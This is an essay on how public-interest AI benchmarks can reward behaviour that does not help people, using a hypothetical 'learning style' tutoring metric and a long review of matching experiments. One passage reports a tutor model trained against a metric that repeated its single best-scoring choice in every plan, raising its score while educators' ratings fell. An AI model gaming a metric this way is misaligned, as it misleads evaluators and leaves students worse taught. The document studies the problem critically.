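# Construct validity in public-interest AI evaluations, with learning styles as the test case

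## What public-interest AI evaluations reward

A public-interest evaluation is a test meant to measure or encourage AI systems' benefit to people or society, not just their capability. While an ordinary test might count how many math problems a model solves, a public-interest evaluation might check whether the model teaches math well or leaves users better able to make their own decisions. Several groups now build or propose such tests, partly because they hope AI companies will compete on them as they already do on coding and math.

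Suppose one of these tests includes the item "The tutor adapts its explanation to the student's learning style." This item is invented, but real ones come close to it. A learning style is a supposed lasting trait that determines which mode of instruction suits a person best, so that a "visual learner" would learn better from diagrams and an "auditory learner" from a spoken explanation. The item may be worthless, because if people do not have learning styles in this sense, or if matching instruction to the style does not help them learn, a model with a perfect score has learned a habit that does nothing for students. Experiments have found little support for matching. A test designer might still include the item because good teachers do adjust to their students, many people think of themselves as one kind of learner or another, and it is easy to check whether a student who asked for pictures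 got them.

### Benchmarks, metrics and judges

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a fixed package of data, tasks and metrics that lets people compare models with one another or over time. Many benchmarks consist of a list of prompts and a list of expected answers, as *Benchmarks 101* (2025) explains, a primer from Aspen Digital, the technology program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute. A metric is one scored item of a benchmark.

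Unlike a math problem, "explains things well" has no answer key, so designers write a description of the behavior they want, often called a rubric, and have someone check responses against it. *EduBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models in educational settings, scores personalization from 1 to 10. A response earns a 9 or 10 if its content and advice closely fit the student's "level/traits/needs," and a 1 or 2 if it shows no personalization. The criterion doesn't specify which traits count, so a grader could give full marks for adapting to a learning style. Other designers use a yes-or-no check, as in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, where each metric is one observable behavior labeled beneficial or harmful.

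A large benchmark can produce tens of thousands of responses to grade, so designers often use an LLM judge, a language model that receives another model's output and the criterion and returns a verdict. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for math tutoring, tests "student adaptivity" this way. It puts one of two short student profiles into the tutor's instructions and collects the tutor's explanation of a problem. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then grades whether the explanation suits the profile, without any student taking part.

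### How scores steer what developers build

Benchmarks influence how developers build models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. A flaw in the scoring can therefore become a flaw in the model. Their main case is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Most popular benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know," so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

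OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other, o4-mini, declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

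Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four newer models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Across 4,326 questions, the remedy reduced wrong answers for every model, but also right ones. A developer who chose between versions on accuracy alone would therefore reject it. The experiment demonstrates this incentive without showing that any particular company acted on it.

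*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, found no statistically significant evidence that labs inflate their scores on the tests they advertise. It divided benchmarks into those on which at least one major lab had published a result and those on which none had, then estimated models' capabilities from each group separately. If labs were inflating their scores, the two estimates should have differed. But this kind of test can only detect scores that are higher than a model's general ability would predict. It would miss a broader influence, in which a whole field works on a problem because a respected benchmark exists for it. Aspen Digital gives the benign example of a benchmark for predicting protein structures, which inspired the creation of AlphaFold, the AI system that greatly advanced such predictions.

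The effect is much easier to see when developers train a model directly against a metric. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) did this with an AI tutor in *The learner who does not learn*. They wrote 2,000 short cases, each describing a learner, and asked the tutor to plan five learning activities for each. Their metric scored every choice in the plan, such as how much support to give, from -1 to +1 for how well it fitted the learner's prior knowledge, stage and circumstances. They then trained a second, openly available model to do better on the weakest cases. The average score for those cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which version had produced each plan, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

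This happened because the metric scored each choice separately and took the average, so the way to get the highest score was to find the best single choice and repeat it in all five activities. The trained model did that in every case. Real instruction changes as the student learns, and the educators noticed the repetition. Training against the metric made the tutoring worse even though the metric rested on much better-established ideas than learning styles, such as fitting support to what a student already knows.

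### Two proposals to reward public benefit

If scores influence what developers build, benchmarks can be designed to direct that work toward public goals. In *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), Aspen Digital proposes benchmarks tied to the UN Sustainable Development Goals, targets in areas such as hunger, health and education that all UN member states adopted in 2015. Aspen Digital chose hunger as its first subject. Ending hunger was among the public's top priorities in a 2021 poll of 20,000 adults in 28 countries. Progress toward that goal was badly behind schedule, and only 3.6% of some 13,600 AI projects in a database devoted to the goals addressed it.

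The plan is to ask people who know the problem what they need before bringing in the technology. Public-interest experts and AI researchers would agree on targets together, developers would compete to build benchmarks that meet those targets, and a mixed panel would judge the entries. For *Feeding the Future* (2026), Aspen Digital surveyed food security practitioners and deliberately left AI out of the questions. In the survey, 115 people ranked six broad challenges and 98 chose among strategies for addressing them. The top strategy was to promote inclusive land governance through participatory policy and legal processes, which few technologists would have put first. Aspen Digital's *AI for Food Security Working Group* has taken up that strategy for 2026, so the benchmarks would reward AI capabilities that help people take part in decisions about land.

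This process relies mostly on practitioners' judgment about what matters and what would work. That judgment is good evidence about priorities, especially since Aspen Digital gave more weight to responses from people who work in regions with more hunger, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Expertise in policy and governance was the most common kind among the respondents, which may help explain why a governance strategy ranked first. Even if the strategy is right, someone would still have to show that a model with a high score makes land governance more inclusive, and that this in turn reduces hunger. Aspen Digital leaves the study of impacts after a model is built to other organizations.

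*It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), by University of Texas legal scholar Kevin Frazier, makes the second proposal. Its title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Frazier wants labs that compete for leaderboard rankings to compete on problems of public welfare, and suggests challenges such as detecting early diabetic eye disease with over 95% accuracy or predicting flash floods six hours ahead. In education, a model would write six-month learning plans in basic science and math for "diverse student profiles," and the plans would have to raise learning by an average of two grade levels.

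This is a demanding standard of evidence on paper, because the plans earn credit only if students learn more. Frazier also wants objectively measurable tasks, regular updates by experts, and expert reviews of safety and practical use. But finding out whether a six-month plan works takes at least six months, real students and a comparison group, and Frazier does not describe how a benchmark would supply them. AI companies release new models far more often than that. A benchmark team under pressure could easily end up grading the plans instead of the learning, by asking whether each plan suits its student's profile. If a profile describes the student as a visual learner, the team would be using the invented metric from the start of this section. Frazier argues, plausibly, that complex, real-world tasks are harder to game, but this metric could give wrong results even if nobody gamed it.

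### Behavior and outcome

Both proposals depend on a distinction between the model's behavior, such as offering a diagram, and the outcome for the person, such as remembering the material a month later. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction between first-order effects, meaning a system's immediate output, and second-order effects, meaning the longer-term consequences of its use. It associates benchmarking with first-order effects and argues that evaluators need other methods to learn whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work, including studies of people using the technology in its ordinary setting.

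For AI tutors, several kinds of evidence fall between the two ends, and they are easy to confuse. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) lists human grading against a rubric, an LLM judge's verdict, a simulated student's next reply, success on the task at hand, and a later assessment of human learners, and warns that these are "not interchangeable evidence." A simulated student's reply, for example, is the behavior of another model. Only the later assessment comes close to measuring what parents and schools care about.

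Scoring behavior can still be reasonable. Hospitals check whether staff wash their hands, rather than waiting to count infections, because earlier research established that handwashing prevents them. The value of a behavioral metric depends on such research linking the behavior to the outcome, so the metric becomes a problem when that research is missing or contradicts the assumed link.

### Four claims behind a metric

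Anyone who reads a high score on the learning-style metric as good news for students relies on four separate claims.

- The scoring claim is that graders can tell whether the rewarded behavior is present. Here, they can tell whether the tutor changed its explanation to suit the style in the student's profile.
- The attribute claim is that the trait of the user to which the behavior responds exists and can be measured. Here, students really do have lasting learning styles, and a tutor can find out which student has which.
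- The benefit claim is that the behavior causes the good outcome for which the metric stands. Here, students learn more because the explanation matches their style.
- The transfer claim is that behavior in the test predicts behavior in ordinary use. Here, a tutor that adapts to a profile written by the test designers also adapts to real students, who may never mention a style at all.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Imagine a test in which a simulated student says, "I'm a visual learner," and asks how vaccines work. The tutor replies with a labeled diagram. Three human graders and an LLM judge all agree that it adapted to the student's style, and they would agree again next week. The scoring claim holds about as well as anyone could wish. (It does not always hold so well. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an LLM judge gave nearly top marks to every system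 on several criteria and proved less discerning than expert teachers.)

The graders' agreement doesn't show whether the attribute claim is true, because they checked the reply against a sentence in the conversation that may report only a liking for pictures. Even a real and steady preference can be poor evidence of how someone learns. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a system that adapts a tutor's answers to the choices students make, and cautions that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best supports learning.

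The benefit claim can be false even if the attribute claim is true, because a trait may exist without mattering for instruction. Students differ in height, for example, but nobody would expect a tutor to teach better by taking height into account. The diagram might also help for a reason unrelated to style, perhaps because a diagram of an immune response helps nearly everyone. In that case, the "visual" students do well and the metric appears to work, but the tutor withholds a useful diagram from every student labeled "auditory."

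Rewarding such a behavior has a cost, and it is possible to put the cost in a formula. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt an economic model of how to pay a worker whose performance is hard to measure. A benchmark designer decides how much weight each item gets, and a lab then spends effort where the weighted score will rise. For a benchmark with a single item, the best weight is

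v* = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the value to society of improvement on the item, x is how readily the lab's effort improves it, s is the noise in the measurement, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. The learning-style metric would probably look excellent on two of these counts, since the behavior is easy to train (a high x) and easy to grade consistently (a low s). But if matching does not help students, w is zero and so is the best weight. Should the designer give the item a weight of 1 anyway, the model puts the net effect on society at -(x + rs)/2. This is a pure loss, and it grows with x: the easier the behavior is to train, the more effort the lab pours into it.

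## The matching hypothesis and the experiment that could confirm it

The matching hypothesis is the claim that people learn more when instruction fits their learning style. It combines the attribute claim behind the invented tutoring metric, that people have lasting styles, with the benefit claim, that teaching to those styles helps them learn. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) calls it the meshing hypothesis and describes the kind of experiment that could confirm it. Four cognitive psychologists wrote the review at the request of the journal *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*.

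They also define a broader hypothesis, that students learn more when teaching takes account of their style in some way. This could be true even if the matching hypothesis were false. If "visual learners" learned more from speech, for example, a teacher would have a reason to identify them, but a tutor that gave them diagrams would be using the less effective method.

### Where learning-style theories came from

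Most learning-style theories sort people into types. Pashler and colleagues trace this approach to the psychiatrist Carl Jung, whose theory of personality types shaped the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a personality test that became popular in the 1940s. Its success encouraged others to build tests that sort learners similarly. Objective studies have found little evidence that people fall into distinct Myers–Briggs groups, but the test remains popular.

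The field has since grown very large. In *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning*, Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004) counted 71 schemes and classed 13 of them as major. Many of the others were minor adaptations of a leading scheme. Theorists disagree even about whether a style can change. Gregorc believes that styles are God-given and that working against one's own leads to ill health, while others describe preferences that may vary from task to task.

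VARK (visual, aural, read/write and kinesthetic) is the scheme closest to the popular idea of visual and auditory learners. One of the 16 questions in VARK-Learn's *The VARK Questionnaire (Version 8.01)* (2019) asks how the respondent would learn best to assemble a wooden table that came in parts. Choosing diagrams of each stage counts toward the visual score, advice from someone who has done it before toward the aural score, written instructions toward the read/write score, and a video of a person assembling a similar table toward the kinesthetic score.

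Pashler and colleagues describe Kolb's Learning Style Inventory as placing people on two scales, neither of which is based on the senses. One runs from concrete to abstract perception and the other from active experimentation to reflective observation. Someone who is abstract and active is a "converger," for example, and someone who is concrete and reflective is a "diverger." Respondents rate statements about themselves, such as that they learn best when they listen and watch carefully.

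The Dunn and Dunn scheme is much broader, covering preferences about sound, light, temperature, seating, food, time of day and working alone, as well as visual, auditory, kinesthetic and tactile learning. A typical item is "I study best when the lights are dim." Teachers receive a profile of each student and are supposed to adapt lessons and surroundings to the student's strong preferences. According to Coffield and colleagues, the scoring system gives most people at least one strong preference, so most students appear to need some kind of matching.

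Engineering professors have their own scheme, which Felder and Silverman built partly from Jung's and Kolb's ideas in *Learning and Teaching Styles in Engineering Education* (1988). Its current questionnaire, the Index of Learning Styles (ILS), has 44 items. One of them, which appears in *Richard Felder’s Responses to Frequently Asked Questions about the ILS*, is about solving math problems. Respondents choose between usually working toward the solution one step at a time and often just seeing the solution, then struggling to figure out the steps.

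These schemes can give the same person different labels. Felder and Silverman list films among the things that visual learners remember best, but on the VARK questionnaire a preference for video counts as kinesthetic. VARK also has a separate category for written text, while Felder eventually grouped it with speech as "verbal," reasoning that the brain generally converts written words into spoken ones. A metric that rewards adapting to "the student's learning style" without naming a scheme therefore leaves graders to decide what a style is.

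### What a learning style is not

Students differ in many ways that matter for teaching, and several of these differences are easy to mistake for learning styles.

A stated preference is the easiest thing to mistake for evidence of how someone learns best. The VARK questionnaire is titled "How Do I Learn Best?", but its instructions are to choose the answer that best explains one's preference. Pashler and colleagues accept that people have such preferences and that they are fairly stable, but deny that a preference shows which kind of teaching works best for that person.

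Felder and Silverman's 1988 model had a scale for inductive learners, who move from examples to principles, and deductive learners, who move from principles to examples. Felder later came to believe that inductive teaching is best for students below graduate level, although many or most of them say they prefer deductive teaching. In a 2002 preface to the paper, Felder wrote that he dropped the scale so that instructors could not use students' preferences to justify traditional lectures. If Felder is right about induction, a metric that rewarded tutors for following that preference would reward worse teaching.

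In *The Scientific Status of Learning Styles Theories*, Willingham, Hughes and Dobolyi (2015) distinguish ability, which is how well people do things, from style, which is how they do them. For example, two basketball players can be equally good even though one takes risks and the other plays conservatively.

Ability can be hard to tell apart from learning style. A student with an excellent memory for spoken words outscores her classmates whenever the lesson is a recording. She looks like an auditory learner, but she may still learn more from a diagram than from a recording. Comparing her with her classmates shows her ability, but to find a learning style we would have to compare how much she learns from each method.

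An ability can also look like a learning style. Willingham and colleagues cite limited evidence that people who think they are good with mental images sometimes turn words into images without being asked, and that this can help them. Willingham and colleagues describe this as "ability appearing as a style," though an observer might call such a person a visual learner.

Prior knowledge can also make people appear to have different learning styles. A pianist who reads sheet music fluently may learn a new song fastest from the page, while one who plays by ear may learn it fastest from a recording. They need different methods, as visual and auditory learners are said to. But a learning style is supposed to stay the same across subjects and settings. A year of lessons in reading music might remove the difference between the pianists, and that difference gives no guidance on how either should study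 chemistry.

Access needs are separate from learning styles. A blind student needs a spoken or tactile version of a printed diagram because they can't see the printed one. A harder case is a student with dyslexia who tells a tutor, "I'm an auditory learner," and asks it to read a passage aloud. Whether or not learning styles exist, the tutor should do so, because reading may be slow and tiring for this student. A benchmark team that removed a learning-style metric would need to keep rewarding this kind of help.

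Suppose a teacher adds diagrams to every lecture "for the visual learners," the whole class does better on the next test, and the teacher credits learning styles. The improvement gives no evidence that matching works, because every student received the same words and pictures.

Some supporters of learning styles favor this kind of teaching. Felder and Silverman advise instructors to combine visual and verbal material because doing so reinforces learning for all students. ASCD's *Responding to the Research* (2010), a reply to Pashler and colleagues from proponents of style-based teaching, argues that teaching to the full range of styles works better than confining each student to one. The reply fairly points out that evidence against matching is not evidence against varied teaching. But a teacher who gives every student the full range doesn't need to know any student's style.

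There may be reasons other than matching to identify a student's learning style. Neil Fleming and Colleen Mills, who introduced VARK in 1992, meant the questionnaire to prompt students to reflect on their preferences and change their own study methods, according to an excerpt reproduced by Harvard University. That claim differs from the matching hypothesis and would need a different experiment, perhaps one that gave the questionnaire to a random half of a class. The invented metric, however, still depends on the matching hypothesis.

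### Four conditions for a fair test

Teachers can rarely separate these possibilities in everyday teaching. Willingham and colleagues describe a teacher who tries several explanations that fail to help a struggling student, then draws a diagram, and the student understands. The teacher naturally concludes that the student is a visual learner, but cannot tell, because nobody saw how the student would have done without the diagram or how other students would have done with it.

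Pashler and colleagues set out an experiment that makes both comparisons. It has four conditions:

- Researchers use a measure of learning style to sort learners into at least two groups. Without the groups, an experiment can show which method works better on average, but not whether the answer depends on style.
- Researchers randomly assign the learners in each group to at least two methods, such as pictures and speech. If students chose for themselves, the most motivated auditory learners might all pick the recording, and their motivation would make matching look effective. Both groups also need both methods. If every student received matched instruction, researchers would have nothing to compare it with.
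- Everyone takes the same final test. If visual learners labeled a diagram and auditory learners answered questions aloud, a difference in scores might come from the tests instead of the teaching.
- The method that produces the best average score in one group is not the method that produces the best average score in the other. This result is a crossover interaction.

Even a test that all students take can favor one teaching method. A diagram-labeling test probably favors students who learned from pictures, whatever their learning style. Researchers therefore need a test that reflects what students are supposed to learn.

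People overlook the fourth condition most often, partly because a simpler comparison seems good enough. Comparing all the matched students with all the unmatched students can mislead, as three sets of invented scores show.

### A crossover interaction

Suppose the visual and auditory groups are the same size, and half of each learns from pictures and half from speech. Their average scores on the final test are as follows.

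| | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Visual group | 80 | 70 |
| Auditory group | 65 | 75 |

The visual group scores 10 points higher with pictures than with speech, and the auditory group scores 10 points higher with speech than with pictures. Matched students average 77.5, the mean of 80 and 75. Mismatched students average 67.5, the mean of 70 and 65, so matching raises the average score by 10 points.

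The realistic alternative to matching is to use one method for all students, since a school or tutor would hardly choose to mismatch everyone. Using only pictures or only speech would give an average of 72.5. Matching beats either one by 5 points, so this result still supports the matching hypothesis, but the practical benefit is half the gap in the first comparison.

The groups do not have to be equally good students. If the visual group scored 90 with pictures and 80 with speech, while the auditory group scored 45 with pictures and 55 with speech, the best method would still differ between them. A result could also meet this requirement and contradict the matching hypothesis. If the visual group did better with speech and the auditory group with pictures, the broader learning-styles hypothesis would gain support, but matching instruction to style would lower scores.

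### An interaction without a crossover

In the next example, the groups are again the same size.

| | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Visual group | 80 | 60 |
| Auditory group | 75 | 70 |

Here pictures add 20 points for the visual group and only 5 for the auditory group. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the method depends on the group. Matched students average 75, and unmatched students average 67.5, so matching appears to add 7.5 points. A study that reported only this comparison would seem to confirm the hypothesis.

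But both groups learn best from pictures. If everyone learned from pictures, the average score would be 77.5, which is 2.5 points higher than with matching. The auditory students would score 5 points lower, on average, with a tutor that taught to their supposed style than with pictures.

Willingham and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which visual learners do better than auditory learners with a silent film and worse with an audiotaped story. They think this would support a learning-styles theory but give teachers no reason to accommodate styles, because everyone learns best from the film. Pashler and colleagues do not count such a pattern as support for the learning-styles hypothesis. The disagreement matters for the attribute claim, because the pattern suggests that the two groups differ in some way, but not for the benefit claim, which fails on either view.

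A graph of these scores can easily mislead. If the horizontal axis shows the method and each line shows a group, the lines cross, because the visual group scores higher than the other group with pictures and lower with speech. If the horizontal axis shows the group and each line shows a method, the line for pictures stays above the line for speech. Pashler and colleagues insist on the second kind of graph because it shows directly whether the best method differs between groups.

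### No interaction at all

Matching can appear to work even if styles make no difference. Suppose pictures add 10 points for everyone and the questionnaire labels 80% of students visual.

| | Share of students | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual group | 80% | 70 | 60 |
| Auditory group | 20% | 70 | 60 |

Under matching, 80% of students learn from pictures and 20% from speech, for an average of 68. Under mismatching, the proportions are reversed and the average is 62. Matching comes out 6 points ahead only because it gives more students the better method, pictures. Giving everyone pictures would raise the average to 70.

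Unequal groups like these are plausible, since Felder and Silverman write that most people of college age and older are visual. Researchers can avoid this error by giving the two groups equal weight, which reduces the apparent gain to zero. Equal weights would not have helped in the previous example, where the groups were already equal.

A little algebra covers all three cases. Let p be the share of students in the visual group, a the number of points that pictures gain over speech in that group, and b the number of points that pictures gain over speech in the auditory group. Then:

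- matching gains pa - (1 - p)b over mismatching
- matching gains -(1 - p)b over pictures for everyone
- matching gains pa over speech for everyone

The first quantity can be positive for many reasons, including a large a or a large p. But matching beats giving everyone pictures only if b is negative, meaning the auditory group learns more from speech. It beats giving everyone speech only if a is positive, meaning the visual group learns more from pictures. Both are true only when there is a crossover in the direction the matching hypothesis predicts.

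A statistically significant interaction is not enough to confirm the hypothesis, because the usual test checks whether a and b differ, not whether they have opposite signs. Pashler and colleagues give an example from research on ability, in which Freebody and Tirre (1985) compared two reading programs among 180 sixth graders and found a significant interaction. Their model predicted that low-ability students would do better in the more structured program and high-ability students in the less structured one, but the data did not establish that students at either level did significantly better in one program than in the other.

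### Is the requirement too strict?

A reviewer of Pashler and colleagues' paper objected that some results without a crossover could still be useful. Suppose pictures raise the visual group's average from 70 to 80 and leave the auditory group at 70. The scores don't cross over, but it might be worth finding out which students benefit and offering pictures only to them. Pashler and colleagues agreed that this could make sense on some assumptions. They added that the objection did not affect their conclusions, because they had found no interactions of this kind in the learning-styles literature.

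The objection is correct, but it changes the purpose of sorting students. Without a crossover, one method serves everyone at least as well as matching does, so a teacher who gave pictures to everyone in this example would get the same scores as one who sorted the students first. Sorting could only save the resources used to give pictures to students who don't need them. That might matter if the "pictures" were hours of work with a specialist, but much less if they were copies of a diagram the teacher had already drawn. In either case, the tutor would be saving resources, while the invented metric stands for better learning.

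The requirement can be met. Pashler and colleagues describe an experiment by Cramer, Post and Behr (1989), who sorted fourth graders by their score on a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complex ones. The children then learned about fractions, either from a teacher who led the whole group through each example or by working through the examples at their own pace. On the harder problems, the high scorers did better at their own pace and the low scorers did better with the teacher in charge. Other studies of ability and structure did not always find this crossover.

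It also shows a limit of the test. These children differed in an ability, and sorting people by prior knowledge or eyesight could produce a crossover too. Blind students would learn more from speech than from printed pictures, while sighted students might do better with the pictures. A crossover shows that it helps to treat two groups differently, but the measure used to sort them has to show how they differ. A benchmark designer who wants to reward adaptation to learning styles needs evidence on both points.

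The requirement is lenient in some respects. A study can meet it without accounting for the cost of assessing students, training teachers and preparing several versions of each lesson, which Pashler and colleagues say only a large and robust effect could justify. A positive result would also support only the classification and teaching methods used in that experiment. A crossover for VARK's visual and aural learners, for example, would not be evidence that Kolb's convergers and divergers need different lessons, or that anyone studies better in dim light.

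## What the matching experiments found

Most experiments that could have confirmed the matching hypothesis did not confirm it. The main complication is a 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that students did somewhat better on average when instruction matched their style. That average supports matching less than it seems to, partly because some of the largest effects came from experiments in which one method worked best for both groups of learners.

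### The 2008 review

Pashler and colleagues searched a literature of several thousand articles for crossover interactions and found at most one study that arguably supported teaching to learning styles.

In that study, Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues (1999) tested 324 gifted high school students for analytical, creative and practical ability. Of these students, 112 who were each much stronger in one ability than in the other two took a summer psychology course at Yale. The researchers randomly assigned them to classes that emphasized analysis, creativity, practical use or memory. Students whose classes matched their strongest ability outscored mismatched students on two of three kinds of assessment.

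Pashler and colleagues considered this tenuous evidence. Sternberg's team removed outlying scores without giving specific reasons, and reported heavily processed scores instead of each group's average on each test. The study also sorted students by ability and used teaching methods that don't correspond to the popular learning-style programs, so it would offer those programs little support even if its results were solid.

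Pashler and colleagues concluded in their review that schools had no adequate reason to use learning-style tests. But they warned against concluding that every version of the idea had failed, since many had "simply not been tested at all." Some untried combination of questionnaire and teaching method might still work. New experiments are therefore worth taking seriously, but a benchmark shouldn't reward matching just because an untested version might work.

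Browsing the literature could easily give a different impression. In *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education*, Newton (2015) examined 109 recent papers from two research databases. Of these, 97 reached a positive conclusion about learning styles, but only one tested matching.

### Five studies in detail

Massa and Mayer (2006) tested something close to what an AI tutor might do. They built a computer lesson on electronics with two kinds of help screen, one that added printed text and one that added diagrams and illustrations. In three experiments, they used nearly 20 measures of preference and ability to sort people into verbal and visual learners. According to Pashler and colleagues, people did no better with the help that matched their supposed style, whichever measure Massa and Mayer used.

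Students whose questionnaires indicated a preference for pictures tended to choose pictorial help. But questionnaire answers did not predict who would learn more from it, and a preference for pictures or words was barely related to measured ability.

Cook, Thompson and colleagues (2009) tested the distinction between "sensing" and "intuitive" learners, which has nothing to do with the senses. They had 123 doctors in training study four modules on outpatient medicine. Sensing learners were expected to do better when a module presented a problem before the information needed to solve it, and intuitive learners when the information came first. The results did not support this prediction. The experiment matters because most of the others compare pictures, text and speech, which leaves schemes such as Kolb's largely untested.

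Rogowsky and colleagues (2015) had adults aged 25 to 40 either read or listen to passages from a history book, then answer written multiple-choice questions. They compared 20 visual learners, for whom reading counted as the matched method, with 21 auditory learners. In 2020 they ran a similar experiment in which 34 fifth graders each read some texts and listened to others.

Papanagnou and colleagues (2016) studied a physical skill instead of texts. They asked medical students what kind of learner they considered themselves to be, then had instructors teach each student individually to place an intravenous needle. The instructor explained the procedure aloud, demonstrated it or guided the student's hands. They measured whether the student succeeded on the first attempt.

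In *Is it really a neuromyth?*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) calculated effect sizes (g) for these last three experiments. An effect size is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A positive g means that a group did better with the method that matched its style.

| Experiment | Group | Learners | Effect of matching (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowsky and colleagues (2015) | Auditory | 21 | -0.25, then -0.24 on a second test |
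| | Visual | 20 | -0.11, then -0.20 on a second test |
| Rogowsky and colleagues (2020) | Auditory | 12 | 0.17 |
| | Visual | 22 | -0.12 |
| Papanagnou and colleagues (2016) | Auditory | 52 | -0.07 |
| | Visual | 48 | -0.27 |
| | Kinesthetic | 62 | 0.52 |

In the 2015 reading experiment, auditory learners did slightly better by reading and visual learners did slightly better by listening, the reverse of the crossover that matching predicts. However, the groups were so small that the margin of error on each effect is about 0.8 in either direction. The experiment provides no support for matching, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

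The 2020 experiment was more precise because each child tried both methods. Both groups scored slightly higher when they listened, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The result makes it unlikely that matching benefits the visual group by more than about 0.16.

The kinesthetic learners in the needle experiment are the only group in the table with a sizable gain, and its statistical significance is borderline. The gain also has a simpler explanation than learning styles. If guiding a student's hands is a better way to teach this skill, kinesthetic learners would benefit from their matched method, while visual and auditory learners would do worse with theirs. The numbers fit that explanation but are too imprecise to establish it.

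All three experiments set apart people without a clear style, which limits how their results can be used. Rogowsky and colleagues had to leave out 53 adults in the first experiment and 73 children in the second whose visual and auditory preferences were too similar. Both times, they left out more people than they analyzed. Papanagnou and colleagues separately analyzed students who named several styles. Even if matching worked for people with a clear style, a teacher would still have to decide how to teach everyone else.

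### A meta-analysis with a positive average

Small experiments can miss small benefits, so Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled the results of 21 studies, selected from 6,299 search results. The studies had 1,712 participants and provided 101 effect sizes. All of them compared styles based on a mode of presentation, such as pictures, text or speech. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger mostly followed the design that Pashler and colleagues had set out, but accepted two studies without random assignment.

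The average effect of matching was g = 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. (The body of the paper gives almost the same result, 0.32, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.57.) This small but statistically significant benefit was a surprise, because many researchers in the field had called matching a myth with no evidence behind it. Leaving out the two nonrandomized studies hardly changed the average. A standard check found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, although nearly all the studies came from journals.

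The evidence was poor. Only five studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government program that assesses education research. The others usually failed because researchers had not reported the reliability of their tests, so many of the failures reflect missing information rather than known errors. Nearly all the studies lasted a single session, which leaves open whether any benefit would last a school year.

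The studies' results also varied widely. Tau-squared, an estimate of how much the true effect varies from study to study, was 0.77. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.88, nearly three times the average effect. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger checked whether study design, type of style, study quality or the match between lesson and test explained the differences. None did, though 21 studies may be too few to reveal an explanation.

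The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of effects to expect in new studies. A prediction interval does that. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger do not report one, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

0.31 ± 2.09 × √(0.77 + 0.12²) ≈ 0.31 ± 1.85

Here 0.12 is the standard error of the average, and 2.09 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with 21 studies. The true effect in a new study could therefore be anywhere from about -1.5, a very large harm, to 2.2, a very large benefit. Matching would lower scores in a little over a third of new studies. Both results assume that true effects follow a bell curve, that 0.77 is an accurate estimate of their variance, and that the new study resembles the old ones. With so few studies and several extreme results, the exact limits are not very reliable. But the average is clearly a poor guide to what matching would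 do for a particular school or tutor.

### How one method can look like matching

Much of the variation probably has little to do with learning styles. The most extreme effect in the collection comes from Cuevas and Dawson (2018), who asked 183 students to remember 20 statements. Some students visualized each statement, while others thought about how it would sound. Visualizing worked far better for both visual and auditory learners, so matching produced a very large gain for visual learners (2.13) and an even larger loss for auditory learners (-2.87).

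The losses exceeded the gains in that experiment, but in others the gains were larger, so a method that was better for everyone produced a positive average for matching. Three studies of people learning English show this. Rassaei (2018) gave students reading passages with definitions of new words, either in text or as audio. Rassaei (2019) corrected students' use of articles such as "a" and "the" in the same two ways, and Mujtaba and colleagues (2022) compared audio and text lessons on grammar. Each study reported four effects per group, and the table gives simple averages of those effects.

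| Study | Effect of matching, auditory group | Effect of matching, visual or read/write group | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rassaei (2018) | 2.16 | -1.38 | 0.39 |
| Rassaei (2019) | 1.69 | -0.18 | 0.76 |
| Mujtaba and colleagues (2022) | 1.46 | -0.58 | 0.44 |

Audio came out ahead for both groups in every study, even though all three figures in the last column are higher than the overall average of 0.31 and seem to favor matching. The negative numbers mean that students who supposedly learned best from text did better with audio. The auditory groups gained more from audio, so the results show an interaction without a crossover.

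A positive average therefore can't establish the matching hypothesis. Adding more experiments makes the average more precise, but it still combines gains and losses.

### How often both groups gained

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also looked at each group separately. They counted a crossover whenever at least two style groups did better with matched instruction on the same outcome measure. This happened on 11 of 42 measures, or 26%. They also found 12 studies that met their other criteria but did not report enough statistics for the meta-analysis, and put the share of crossovers among them at 25%. (Their own descriptions actually identify four such studies out of 12, which is a third.)

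The count included any effect above zero, however small. On four of the 11 measures, at least one of the two effects was below 0.15. The crossover in Chen and Sun (2012), for example, had effects of 0.11 and 0.08.

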